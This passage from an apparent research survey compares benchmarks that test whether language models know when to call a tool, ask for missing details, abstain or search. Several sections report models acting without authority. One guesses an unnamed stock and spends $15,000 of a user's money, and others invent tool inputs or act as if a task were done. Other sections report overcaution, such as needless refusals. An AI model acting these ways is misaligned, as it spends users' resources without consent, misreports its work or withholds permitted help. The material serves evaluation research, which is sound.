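The GPT-4 models did better overall than the open models, with 64% correct for GPT-4-Turbo, 61% for GPT-4o and 54% for GPT-4o-mini. The comparison is loose, though, because the researchers sorted the GPT-4 models' free responses but had the open models choose among four prepared ones. GPT-4-Turbo scored highest on this test but made needless calls on nearly two thirds of BFCL's irrelevance queries, so the two tests evidently measure different things.

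GPT-4o called a tool on 26% of the questions that came without tools, GPT-4-Turbo on 22% and GPT-4o-mini on 41%. These models had to write the call themselves, so they invented a tool. The open models only had to prefer a call already written out as one of the four options, which is a milder fault. Llama 3.1 8B did so on 67% of these questions. The sample used for the GPT models had only 18 questions without tools, so a few different responses would change their rates substantially.

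An earlier benchmark, ToolBeHonest (Zhang and colleagues, 2024), measures invented tools indirectly. The model judges whether a task is solvable with the listed tools, and Ross and colleagues interpret a wrong "solvable" as a sign that the model imagines a tool it does not have. But a model could misjudge the task and still not call an invented tool. ToolBeHonest also has no questions with missing details.

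### Teaching restraint without too much of it

Ross and colleagues suspected that models made bad tool calls because their training data contained few examples of any other response. They tested this by training three versions of each of two small models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. The first version had ordinary fine-tuning on tool calls. The second had When2Call-style examples added to the fine-tuning data, with questions and refusals among the correct responses. The third had the ordinary fine-tuning followed by preference training, which shows the model a better and a worse response to the same query and raises the probability of the better one. Half of the preference pairs contained a correct tool call and a damaged one, such as a call missing a required input, so that the model would keep training on correct calls while it learned when to refuse.

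The results for the larger model, in percent, were:

| | Ordinary fine-tuning | When2Call examples added | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| When2Call: called when it should | 97 | 88 | 77 |
| When2Call: asked when it should | 27 | 71 | 64 |
| When2Call: declined when it should | 17 | 40 | 66 |
| Chose a call with no tools supplied | 19 | 7 | 1 |
| BFCL live questions: correct calls | 62.2 | 57.5 | 62.5 |
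| BFCL irrelevance: no call | 36 | 61 | 78 |

Adding the examples to fine-tuning made the larger model better at withholding tool calls but worse at making them. Its score for correct calls on BFCL fell by about 5 points, and the smaller model's fell by 6. With preference training, the larger model's BFCL score did not fall, and the smaller model's fell by 4 points. Ross and colleagues conclude that preference training better balances withholding calls with making them correctly.

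On When2Call questions that needed a call, the preference-trained model made one 77% of the time, less often than either of the other versions. It said it was unable to answer 11% of these questions, compared with under 1% for the model trained only on the examples. Some of this extra caution may come from the test's format. The refusals used in preference training were worded much like the test's prepared "unable to answer" option, which could lead the model to assign that option a higher probability than a refusal it would write itself. The extra caution does not appear on BFCL, where the model writes its own calls.

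A model can also ask too little, even after training meant to make it ask. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes fine-tuning a small model on simulated tasks that required it, among other things, to ask for missing information. Its success rate on BFCL conversations with a missing detail rose from 15.5% to 22.5%. On single questions, however, it missed 272 that the original model had got right and corrected only 157 of the original's errors. Among 122 newly missed questions that called for a tool, it responded to only 5 with a question, so asking too much was not the cause. In a sample of the failures, it typically picked the tool closest in topic and made up the inputs. So it had learned to ask for missing details in conversations like the ones it trained on, but still guessed them elsewhere.

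### When the missing piece arrives a turn later

When2Call evaluates only the model's first response. In a longer conversation, the user may then supply what was missing, and the model should switch from asking to calling the tool. BFCL tests this with 800 conversations in simulated services such as a file system, a stock-trading account and a car's controls. The conversations are split into four groups of 200, all based on the same scenarios. The base group gives the model everything it needs, and the long-context group adds a lot of extra text. In the other two groups, something the model needs is missing for one turn.

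In the missing-function group, the user makes a request, but the tool for it is not on the list. *Critical-State RL* (2026) describes the next message as containing no new request, only an announcement that the tool is now available. In the missing-parameter group, the tool is available from the start, but the user leaves out a required value and gives it in the next message. Under BFCL's official definition, the model should make no tool call on the incomplete turn and should ask for what is missing.

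Liu and Han (2026), in *Asking Earns Nothing*, follow one missing-parameter conversation through all ten models they ran. On the first turn, the user asks to buy 100 shares at $150 each and does not name the company. The model should ask which one. On the second turn, the user names Apple, and the model should place the order. The user later wants to see the order's details, cancel it and log out. The models handled the first two turns in very different ways:

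| Model | First turn: no company named | Second turn: the user names Apple | BFCL's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 and gemma-4-31B-it | Asks which company | Places the order | Pass |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Makes four lookups, then says it will not guess | Places the order | Pass |
| gemma-4-E4B-it | Tries an order with a question mark for the company, then asks | Places the order | Pass |
| gpt-5.4, instructed not to ask | Orders a made-up stock, which the simulator rejects | Places the order | Pass |
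| Qwen3.6-27B | Guesses Apple and buys the shares | Makes no call | Fail |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Asks which company | Only checks the share price and account | Fail |

Qwen3.8-Max's lookups showed that the order would use $15,000 of a $16,000 balance, which is a good reason not to guess. Qwen3.6-27B guessed, happened to be right, and spent the $15,000. It failed the item for an unrelated reason. It had already bought the shares, so it had nothing left to do on the second turn, where BFCL required a call. The version of gpt-5.4 that guessed wrongly passed because the simulator rejected its order and kept no record of it.

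These verdicts follow from how BFCL scores a conversation. Each item has a reference that lists the calls its author expects on every turn. After each turn, the software compares the state of the simulated world with the state the reference would produce, and checks that the model has obtained the same results. If the reference has a call on some turn and the model makes none, the whole item fails. On the incomplete turn, the reference is empty and the software skips the check. A model therefore gets no credit for asking on that turn, and guessing is penalized only if its effects make a later turn fail.

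A model can fail an item by asking a second question. *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026), another study of BFCL's scoring, notes that the user's lines are a fixed script, so nobody responds to what the model asks. If the user says "Apple" and the model asks to confirm the order, the script moves on, and the model fails the item because it made no call where the reference has one. In October 2024, BFCL's maintainers added a rule to check the turn with missing information. They removed it eight days later, explaining that they would look instead at whether the model performed correctly once it had that information.

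### Scoring the turn that BFCL skips

Liu and Han found a way to score the decision using BFCL's own material. Every incomplete conversation has a twin in the base group that makes the same request at the same point with nothing missing. In the twin the model should act, and in the incomplete version it should hold back. They kept 223 pairs in which acting means changing something, such as placing an order or writing a file, and ignored lookups. A model's decision accuracy is

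½ × (share of complete turns on which it acts + share of incomplete turns on which it holds back).

A model that always acts and a model that never acts would both score 50%. The results below are percentages. The official score is for the incomplete versions of the same pairs.

| Model | Official score | Acts when nothing is missing | Holds back when something is missing | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
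| gpt-5.4 | 32.7 | 83.4 | 78.0 | 80.7 |
| gemma-4-31B-it | 50.7 | 97.8 | 59.2 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 47.1 | 89.7 | 66.8 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.5 | 91.5 | 63.2 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58.7 | 97.8 | 56.5 | 77.1 |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 52.0 | 92.4 | 59.2 | 75.8 |
| gemma-4-E4B-it | 22.9 | 83.4 | 52.0 | 67.7 |

These scores are well above chance, but every model still acted on at least a fifth of the turns where it lacked something it needed. The official score ranks gpt-5.4 sixth of seven on these items, but it ranks first on the decision they were written to test. Its lead is narrow enough to be chance, and the first five models are within 4 points of one another. The two Gemma models also had some help from a default prompt that tells the model to point out missing inputs, while the other models had no such prompt.

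When models held back from calling a tool, a judging model classified 87% of their responses as asking for the missing information or reporting that the tool was unavailable, and 5% as carrying on as if the job were done or the value known.

When a tool is missing, a model can sometimes work around the gap instead of asking the user. For example, if the command for moving files is missing, it can copy the file, check the copy and delete the original. Liu and Han replayed attempts of this kind and found that 14% to 24% of them, depending on the model, reached exactly the state the user wanted. BFCL's definition counts these as mistakes. Giving credit for them, and for steps that did not depend on the missing piece, raised every model's score by 3 to 5 points, and gpt-5.4 still ranked first.

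To test what does affect the official score, Liu and Han added a short instruction telling gpt-5.4 to carry out the task and not to ask questions or refuse. The model then tried to change something on 23% of missing-parameter turns, up from 11%. It also acted more often when nothing was missing, so its decision accuracy barely changed. Its official score rose by 13.5 and 16 points on the two incomplete groups and by 23.5 points on the base conversations. Telling gemma-4-31B-it to ask before acting if anything was missing raised its decision accuracy by 4.5 points but lowered its official score in three of the four groups.

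Problems with BFCL explain only part of gpt-5.4's low official score. In over half of the items that it gained under the "don't ask" instruction, it had previously stopped partway through. In one, it asked for a company, learned that it was Tesla, completed the next two turns correctly and then produced nothing for three turns. A user would count that as a failure too. Stopping early has little to do with asking, but it lowers the score on the categories meant to reward asking.

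In *Calibration is the Bottleneck*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) independently noticed the skipped turn. They compared how often a model passes with how often, at any point in the conversation, it asks for a missing parameter or refuses because a function is missing. xLAM-2-70B had the highest overall score, 77.5%, of the open models they tested. It passed 76.5% of the missing-function conversations but refused in only 17% of them. In one example of a pass without refusing, the model calls a function with made-up values such as "1234567890" and "card123". The next turn supplies what was missing, the model recovers, and the final state matches the reference.

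General-purpose models had a different problem with missing parameters. Qwen3-32B asked in 84% of these conversations but passed only 41%, so it usually detected that something was missing and then failed later. Of the closed models, Gemini 3 Pro asked in 85% and gpt-5.4 in 44%. The gpt-5.4 figure seems low, given that Liu and Han found it tried to change something on only 11% of the incomplete turns. Zhao and colleagues' labelling rules probably explain some of the gap. Each response gets a single label, and a tool call or a refusal takes precedence over a question, so a response such as "I can't place this order without a company name. Which one do you want?" could count as a refusal.

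### A user who can respond

*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4o to play the user, so a model that asks for a missing detail gets a reply. This makes it possible to test whether asking helps, which a scripted user does not allow. The benchmark, built at Apple, has 1,032 scenarios and 34 tools for jobs such as sending messages, setting reminders and looking up the weather. The simulated user is given a goal and a list of what it does and does not know, but it still made errors in about 8% of conversations, mostly by making up information.

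ToolSandbox treats a missing detail and a missing tool as separate problems. If the user just says "Create a reminder", the model can ask what the reminder is for and when to set it, then finish the task. In the 224 "insufficient information" scenarios, the researchers remove a tool that the task needs, and asking the user a question cannot restore it.

In one such scenario, the user asks for a reminder to buy chocolate milk at a particular shop at 5 p.m. tomorrow. The model would normally look up the current time, convert "tomorrow at 5" to a date, find the shop's location and save the reminder. Here only the tool that gives the current time is missing, so the model can do most of the job but has to notice that one early step is impossible. Lu and colleagues consider this much harder than BFCL's irrelevance queries, where the tools often have no connection with the task.

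ToolSandbox scores a conversation using "milestones", events that should happen, and "minefields", events that must not. The milestones give a score between 0 and 1, and hitting any minefield sets the score to 0. In one scenario without the current time, calling the tool that computes the difference between two times is a minefield, because the model would have to invent at least one of the inputs. The prompt told every model not to assume values and to ask if a request was ambiguous, but GPT-4 invented the current time, made the call and scored 0.

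| Model | Several tool calls needed | Detail missing at first | Needed tool removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80 | 75 | 42 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 74 | 67 | 22 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70 | 67 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50 | 37 | 76 |
| Mistral-7B | 10 | 8 | 77 |
| Gorilla-Openfunctions-v2 | 8 | 9 | 69 |

The ranking in the last column is almost the reverse of those in the other two. Mistral-7B had the best score when a tool was missing but did very poorly when the tools were available. It often mistook a request for a programming exercise and wrote code instead of a call, so it never reached the minefields. Lu and colleagues call its high score a side effect. Among the models that did well on the other tasks, Claude 3 Opus had the best score when a tool was missing. A score for restraint is meaningful only alongside a score for the same kind of task with the tool available, and Liu and Han's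 twin pairs provide both.

### Asking the model whether something is missing

Treviño, Contant and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models*, tested whether models notice when a detail or tool is missing. They collected 906 working tools that need no login and had GPT-4o write 575 queries for them, which people then checked. They manually removed key details to make 599 under-specified queries, and removed tools to make 575 queries with a tool unavailable. Before attempting a task, each model answered "yes", "no" or "I don't know" to whether it had enough information or the right tools. Any answer other than "yes" counted as noticing the problem. Five runs of GPT-4o then voted on whether the final response solved the query.

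| Model | Said "yes" when nothing was missing | Noticed a missing detail | Noticed a missing tool | Solved despite a missing detail | Solved despite a missing tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94 | 42 | 70 | 31 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 18 | 6 | 36 | 28 |
| Qwen-72B | 94 | 8 | 3 | 40 | 15 |
| Llama 405B | 100 | 11 | 2 | 25 | 24 |
| Llama 70B | 99 | 19 | 36 | 29 | 7 |
| Llama 8B | 100 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 11 |

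GPT-4o answered that it had the right tools for every complete query and for 94% of those with a tool removed, so its "yes" gave almost no indication of whether a tool was missing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model that distinguished the two cases most of the time. Larger models were not consistently better, since Llama 70B detected more problems than both the larger and the smaller Llama.

Noticing a problem did not lead to more solved tasks, perhaps partly because of how the researchers measured success. In one example, they removed the city from a weather query, leaving only "What is the weather?" A model that picks a city and reports its weather seems to have answered the query, and a judge who sees only the shortened version can't tell that the city is wrong. GPT-4o was judged to have solved 36% of the under-specified queries, and in nearly all of these it had said beforehand that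 it had enough information. A model that said it didn't have enough information skipped the task, so an honest "no" could never count as a success.

The missing-tool figures also need care, because in 261 of those queries the missing tool did something a person could easily do, such as telling a random joke. A model can tell a joke without a tool, so "yes" is a reasonable response even though it counts as a failure to notice. On the other 314 queries, whose tools did things like simulating a rocket launch, Claude noticed the tool was missing 85% of the time and GPT-4o 9%, so the easy cases don't explain the large difference between the two models.

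Treviño and colleagues also let the models ask a person for help during the task. On under-specified queries, models asked between 21% and 61% of the time and solved substantially more tasks. When a tool was unavailable, help did not improve results, even where the person could easily have done the tool's job. The user can usually supply a missing detail in a word or two once the model asks, but when a tool is missing, the model has to work out which part of the task it can hand over and what to do with the result.

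More recent models still have trouble with both. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), which tests how models plan tasks, includes tasks that are impossible because a tool is missing, information is missing or the instructions contradict each other. GPT-5 did best overall. Models were far better at spotting an outright contradiction than at noticing missing information, which they often made up. Open models tended to attempt tasks even when they lacked the necessary tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did poorly when a tool was missing, although its predecessor had been the best at noticing missing tools in the earlier test by Treviño's team. One of many differences between the tests is that the earlier one asked the model directly whether it had the right tools, while a model making a plan has to check this without being asked.

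## How do tests tell whether a model knows when to search?

The need for a search is harder to label than the need for most other tools. Every model needs a tool to find today's temperature or book a table, so those requests are easy to label. Whether a model needs to search for the answer to a factual question depends on what it learned in training. Suppose a football club changed its manager in March 2025, and a user asks who manages it. A large model trained on text up to the end of 2025 can probably answer without searching. A small model trained on the same text may never have learned the name, and a model whose training text ends in 2024 will name the previous manager. Checking whether the tool is relevant to the question doesn't help either, because a search engine is relevant to almost any factual question.

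Models differ greatly in how often they search. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, sent the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations to four models. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash on 584, Grok-4.3 on 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. Instructions explain part of the difference. When the researchers gave another OpenAI model, o4-mini, the search instructions from GPT-5.3-chat's system prompt, its searches fell from 634 to 478, still more than three times as many as GPT-5.3-chat's. But nobody had labelled which prompts needed a search, so these rates can't show whether GPT-5.3-chat searches too little or Claude too much. To test that, researchers need one group of questions that require a search and another that don't. They have formed these groups by the date of the facts, by the obscurity of the subject,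 and by checking what models get wrong without retrieval.

### Recent news and common facts

MeCa-RAG, the retrieval part of the MeCa benchmark, divides its questions by date. Li and colleagues based the 150 queries that need retrieval on news articles from the previous few months, and the 150 that don't on well-known facts such as "The Earth orbits the Sun". GPT-4-turbo wrote the user questions from this material. As in the rest of MeCa, the tested model outputs only a decision on whether it needs the tool and never uses it.

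Llama-3-8B got 63% of these decisions right, Mistral-7B and GPT-4-turbo 84%, and GPT-3.5-turbo 86%. Li and colleagues attribute GPT-4-turbo's lower score relative to GPT-3.5-turbo to its more recent knowledge, which led it to request retrieval less often. If so, GPT-4-turbo lost points for knowing more, since "no" is the correct decision for a model that already has the answer. Only a run without tools could confirm this, and until there is one, overconfidence explains the result equally well. The 2-point gap could also be chance, since it amounts to six of the 300 queries.

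The two groups of questions also differ in topic and wording, not just date. A question about last week's by-election reads like news, and one about what the Earth orbits reads like a school quiz. A model could use these differences to sort the questions without relying on what it knows about the answers.

In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) measured how much wording matters. They gave five commercial models, each with its vendor's search tool, 200 multiple-choice questions based on news from 17 and 18 November 2025 and 200 general questions on related themes. One news question asks which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi on 18 November, and one general question asks which agreement regulates the trade in conventional arms. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions and about 1% of the general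 ones.

Of the news questions, 117 contained a time cue such as a year or the word "recent", compared with only one of the general questions. The researchers gave a model 1 point for each news question where it searched and answered correctly, 0 where it searched and answered wrongly, and nearly always −1 where it didn't search, then averaged the points. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored about 0.84 on questions with a time cue and 0.57 to 0.58 on the 83 without one. Some of this drop may come from searches that led to wrong answers. Still, both models must have searched on more than half of the questions without a cue, so they were not relying on time words alone.

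A model may not need to search to answer a question about recent news. With search turned off, GPT-5 mini chose to answer 101 of the news questions and got 72% of them right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The label "needs a search" was therefore doubtful for many of these questions. The model may have worked out the answers from the options or from earlier events.

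Mistral Small searched on only 39 of 191 news questions, and was right on 38 of those. On 90 of the others it chose "not enough information", although its search tool could have supplied the information. An instruction in its prompt to search only for current information or obscure facts may have reduced its searches. Grok 4 Fast had the same instruction and searched anyway, while GPT-5 mini never received it because of an error in the test software.

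### Famous and obscure subjects

A model can also lack a fact because its training text rarely mentions it. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) introduced PopQA to study this. The researchers turned about 14,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database, into questions using templates, such as one asking for a person's occupation. They measured the popularity of each question's subject by its monthly Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 least popular subjects, the largest GPT-3 model answered only 19% correctly, barely more than much smaller models.

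This suggested a simple rule for when to retrieve:

retrieve if v(s) < t(r),

where v(s) is the number of page views of the subject s, and t(r) is a threshold for the type of question r, such as questions about occupations or film directors. The researchers set each threshold to whatever gave the best accuracy on a separate set of questions. With this rule, GPT-3's best result was 46.5%, which was 5.3 points above any method that treated all questions alike. The rule could beat constant retrieval because a bad passage sometimes turned a right answer into a wrong one.

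The best threshold depended on the model. Small models did best when they retrieved for almost every question, while GPT-3 with a keyword search system needed retrieval for only 40% of questions. Rarity doesn't reliably predict whether a model can answer, because the model can often guess an obscure person's nationality from the name.

The page-view rule is a useful baseline for later tests. Once its thresholds are set, it uses Wikipedia page-view counts and no information from the model. If a model decides when to search no better than this rule does, the test has not shown that the model's decisions reflect its own limits.

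### Questions that a model fails without retrieval

In *RetrievalQA*, Zhang, Fang and Chen (2024) tested for ignorance more directly. They gathered 9,336 questions about recent news, fast-changing facts, obscure subjects and the diaries of fictional people. GPT-4 answered each one without retrieval, and the researchers kept only the 1,271 questions on which its answer shared no words with the correct one. They assumed weaker models would fail on these too. Without retrieval, the six models they tested got between 1% and 7% right.

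The other group contains 1,514 questions that GPT-2, a very small model from 2019, could answer by itself. Like MetaTool, this test leaves out questions that some models can answer and others can't, where a model would most need to know its own limits. A test could include these questions by running each model on them several times without tools and using the results to label them for that model.

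The researchers asked five models whether they needed retrieval for each question. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions. The middle column is calculated from the other two and the group sizes.

| Model | Retrieval needed: said "yes" | Retrieval not needed: said "no" | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama (1.1B) | 39 | 58 | 49 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 94 | 9 | 48 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 80 | 14 | 44 |
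| GPT-3.5 | 49 | 71 | 61 |
| GPT-4 | 68 | 84 | 76 |

GPT-4 was the best of the five models at telling questions that need retrieval from those that don't. Zhang and colleagues wrote that the skill does not grow with model size, basing their main conclusions on the first column, where the small Phi-2 does far better than GPT-4. The results on questions that need no retrieval are evidence against this, because Phi-2 said "yes" to almost all of those too.

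The same problem affects the improved prompt, which adds today's date and four worked examples. Most of its apparent gain came from GPT-3.5 saying "yes" more often. The model said "yes" to 86% of the questions that needed retrieval, up from 49%. But it correctly said "no" to only about 51% of the others, down from 71%, so its overall accuracy rose by just 6 points.

All the models were better at recognizing their need for retrieval on new facts than on obscure ones. The wording of the questions is a likely reason. A question about the highest-grossing film of the week hints that the answer changes, but "What is Henry Feilden's occupation?" contains no such hint. The new facts in RetrievalQA date from late 2023 and early 2024, so a model trained since then may already know them. The fictional diaries should stay useful for longer, provided the test doesn't end up in training data.

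### Uncertainty as a trigger for search

Instead of asking the model, a system can measure how uncertain it is. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token w a probability p(w). The entropy of these probabilities is

H = −Σ p(w) log p(w).

The entropy of a model's next-token distribution is near zero when one token has almost all the probability, and high when many tokens are about equally likely. A system can have the model draft an answer without retrieval, average the entropy over the draft's tokens, and search only if the average exceeds a threshold. Another simple measure is how similar the wording is across several sampled answers to the same question.

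More elaborate methods interrupt the model while it writes. FLARE retrieves when a token's probability falls too low. DRAGIN works similarly but ignores common words such as "the" and rewrites the search phrase. Both may retrieve several times for one question.

*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared 27 uncertainty measures with eight elaborate methods, all using Llama 3.1 8B. It used 500 questions from each of six datasets, three with questions about a single fact and three with "multi-hop" questions, which require combining several facts. The table gives the percentage of responses that contained the right answer. Its last two columns show results for whichever method did best on that dataset.

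| Dataset | Never retrieve | Always retrieve once | Best uncertainty measure | Best elaborate method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (single fact) | 44.6 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 49.6 |
| SQuAD (single fact) | 17.6 | 31.2 | 31.8 | 29.8 |
| TriviaQA (single fact) | 63.6 | 61.0 | 66.2 | 66.6 |
| HotpotQA (multi-hop) | 28.6 | 41.0 | 41.4 | 43.8 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (multi-hop) | 31.8 | 37.4 | 38.4 | 45.6 |
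| MuSiQue (multi-hop) | 10.6 | 10.0 | 10.4 | 14.0 |

Simple measures match elaborate methods on single-fact questions but trail them by up to 7 points on multi-hop questions. They need much less computation, with at most two calls to the model and one retrieval per question. DRAGIN called the model four to six times, and Rowen, which compares answers across languages and models, called it at least 28 times.

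The multi-hop results are weak evidence of whether a model knows when to search. On those three datasets, the best uncertainty measure triggered retrieval for 98% or 99% of the questions, so it was almost the same as always retrieving once. The elaborate methods probably did better because they could search again for the next fact. TriviaQA is a better test of the decision whether to search. The best uncertainty measure retrieved for only 28% of its questions and still did better than never retrieving or always retrieving.

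Moskvoretskii and colleagues also tested whether each trigger could predict which questions the model would get wrong without retrieval. They compared pairs of questions, one the model got wrong and one it got right, and measured how often the trigger assigned higher uncertainty to the one it got wrong. Average entropy scored 62% to 74%, depending on the dataset, where chance is 50%. DRAGIN scored only 46% to 58%, although it had the best final accuracy on two datasets. A system can evidently produce good answers even when its trigger has almost no connection with what the model knows.

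How often a model retrieves also depends on the threshold set for its trigger. Zhang and colleagues tested Self-RAG, a version of Llama-2 trained to produce a special token when it should retrieve. On questions that all needed retrieval, it retrieved for every one with the threshold at 0.25, for 23% at 0.5, and for none at 0.75. Thresholds also don't always transfer between datasets. When Moskvoretskii's team fitted them on one dataset and used them on another, the systems often retrieved more than before.

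Another option is to train the model to state its confidence, as in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026). Across five datasets, the trained model gave exactly the right answer to 41.6% of questions and retrieved for 48%. It did better than FLARE and DRAGIN, which retrieved far more often.

### Counting wasted searches

A model that can search repeatedly may waste searches by looking up something it already knows or by continuing after it has found enough. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, counted both kinds of waste together. For each question a model had handled correctly, they removed its searches one at a time, starting from the last, and had it respond again with those that remained. They took the smallest number of searches that still gave a correct response as the number the model had needed.

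Six models averaged 0.62 searches per question when 0.36 would have been enough. That is an excess of about 70%, or roughly one unnecessary search for every four questions. The excess ranged from 43% for Mistral-Small-24B to 85% for Llama-3.3-70B. These figures leave out questions that the model got wrong. Searches are also judged in hindsight. A model that is 60% sure of an answer may reasonably check it, but the check counts as waste if the answer was right all along.

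*Search Wisely* (2025) describes a way to check whether each search was needed. At each search step, the researchers also made the model answer from its own knowledge, and another model compared the answers with and without the search. If the two were equivalent, they counted the search as unnecessary. This rule also counts a search as unnecessary when it leaves a wrong answer unchanged, even though the model lacked the knowledge.

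The opposite error is to stop searching too early. *MetaRAG* (2026) detects this with a judging model that receives the retrieved text, the tested model's reasoning and the correct answer, then assesses whether the tested model should have searched again. *SAAS* (2026) criticizes existing methods for lacking a single mechanism that decides both when to start searching and when to stop.

For their main measure, Xie and colleagues used cost. They define tokens per correctness (TPC) as

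TPC = Σ (g + 0.25x + 500s) / (number of correct responses),

where g is the number of tokens the model writes for a question, x the number it reads, and s the number of searches. The weights reflect typical prices. Suppose a model writes 200 tokens, reads 2,000 and searches once for each question. Each question then costs 200 + 500 + 500 = 1,200, and if half the responses are correct, the TPC is 2,400.

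A higher TPC does not prove that searches were wasted, because useful and useless searches count the same toward it. The clearest evidence of waste comes from changing the search limit. Raising o4-mini's limit from 3 to 19 nearly doubled its TPC, from 4,661 to 9,120, while its overall accuracy slipped from 60.9% to 60.1%. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high nearly tripled the TPC and also left accuracy almost unchanged.

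### Questions that no search can answer

Half of the nearly 1,200 questions in Xie's benchmark, OverSearchQA, have no definite answer. Some ask about the future ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), and some rest on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"). Others leave out a necessary detail ("What is the capital of Georgia?" could refer to the country or the US state). The correct response is to abstain, which includes pointing out the problem or asking what the user meant. The researchers paired the unanswerable questions with answerable ones of similar length and topic, so a model can't easily separate the two groups by subject, which it could do in MeCa-RAG.

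They ran nine models with and without search. The table gives the percentage of correct responses for five of them.

| Model | Answerable, no search | Answerable, with search | Unanswerable, no search | Unanswerable, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.5 | 71.7 | 53.5 | 47.6 |
| o4-mini | 62.5 | 73.2 | 52.3 | 49.2 |
| Kimi-K2 | 62.2 | 72.5 | 50.0 | 50.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.8 | 71.3 | 52.0 | 48.5 |
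| Hermes3-3B | 35.0 | 54.2 | 60.8 | 27.5 |

Search helped every model with answerable questions but made most of them less likely to abstain when they should. Xie and colleagues report an average relative drop of 12.8% in correct abstention, much of it due to one small model, Hermes3-3B. For the other eight models, correct abstention fell from about 53% to 50%. Abstention was poor even without search, especially when a question was missing a detail. Models correctly abstained on only 28% of those questions without search and 22% with it.

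Search results may make abstaining harder because people rarely write pages to say that something is unknown. Only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that there was no answer. Models abstained at least 89% of the time when they found only documents of this kind, but at most 20% of the time when they found only documents that seemed to support an answer. The questions in the two groups may also have differed in difficulty. Adding ten artificial documents per question saying that the answer was unknown raised correct abstention by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the search system ranked them too low.

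Changing the prompt had a larger effect. When six models were told that they could decline to answer, correct abstention rose from 50% to 60% on average, accuracy on answerable questions fell by 1.5 points, and TPC fell by about a quarter. Many of the failures to abstain therefore came from models answering as though they had to, and a test that never mentions the option to decline will understate their ability to recognize unanswerable questions.

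## Should the correct decision depend on the model being tested?

Suppose a user asks for 504 × 61 and the model has a calculator. Whether the model needs it depends on how reliably it multiplies such numbers on its own. A benchmark with fixed labels sets the same correct decision for every model, so it misjudges either the models that need the calculator or those that don't. To set model-specific labels, researchers first run each model without tools and use the results to determine its correct decisions. This removes one kind of error but introduces others, and a fixed label is still better for some queries.

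### Where one label suits every model

With fixed labels, researchers label each query once and test every model against the same key, which saves money and makes scores easy to compare. One label also suits every model when a query depends on live data or private records, so trial runs to confirm this would waste money. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment for Efficient Tool Calling of Large Language Models*, measured tool need separately for each model but accepted that a question about a particular day's weather always requires a tool.

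Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, define the cases in which one label can serve a whole group of models. Let Q(m) be the set of tasks that model m can complete reliably on its own. Then

Q_min = the intersection of Q(m) over all models in the group,

Q_max = the union of Q(m) over all models in the group.

Every model in the group can do the tasks in Q_min without a tool, so "no tool needed" is the right label for all of them. "Tool needed" is right for all of them on tasks outside Q_max, which no model can do without one. For tasks in Q_max but not in Q_min, any fixed label is wrong for at least one model. MetaTool avoided much of this problem by discarding queries that only some of its eight models could answer.

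Both sets depend on which models are in the group. Adding a stronger model can enlarge Q_max, and adding a weaker one can shrink Q_min, so a fixed label can go out of date. MetaTool labels some long calculations as needing a tool because GPT-4 failed them in 2023. A later model that can do them is marked wrong for answering that it needs no tool. The answer key does not account for the tested model's capabilities, even though MetaTool's prompt, reprinted in *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (2025), instructs the model to judge "based on your own capabilities".

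### Ten runs without a tool

Cheng and colleagues label the queries separately for each model. The model answers each query ten times without tools, at a temperature of 0.7 so that its answers can vary. They label the query as needing a tool for that model if any of the ten answers is wrong, and as not needing one otherwise.

A program generated 4,000 arithmetic problems in 13 families, from 21 + 59 to products of three-digit numbers and chains of up to 39 single digits. The test also used the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Two Qwen3 models and two Llama models were tested, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters.

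On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B needed a tool for 14% of the problems and Llama-3.2-3B for 52%. The correct label therefore differs between these two models on at least 37% of the problems. On TruthfulQA, each of the four models needed a tool for between 26% and 31% of the questions, but they did not all fail the same ones.

The researchers then offered each model a calculator or a search tool and recorded whether the model called it. The results are percentages of all queries. The mismatch is the sum of underuse and overuse.

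| Model | Arithmetic: underuse | Arithmetic: overuse | Arithmetic: mismatch | TruthfulQA: underuse | TruthfulQA: overuse | TruthfulQA: mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 38.2 | 41.7 | 17.9 | 13.2 | 31.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.5 | 12.0 | 26.5 | 18.7 | 23.1 | 41.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.1 | 8.4 | 38.5 | 15.9 | 14.9 | 30.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.0 | 15.0 | 54.0 | 20.1 | 12.7 | 32.8 |

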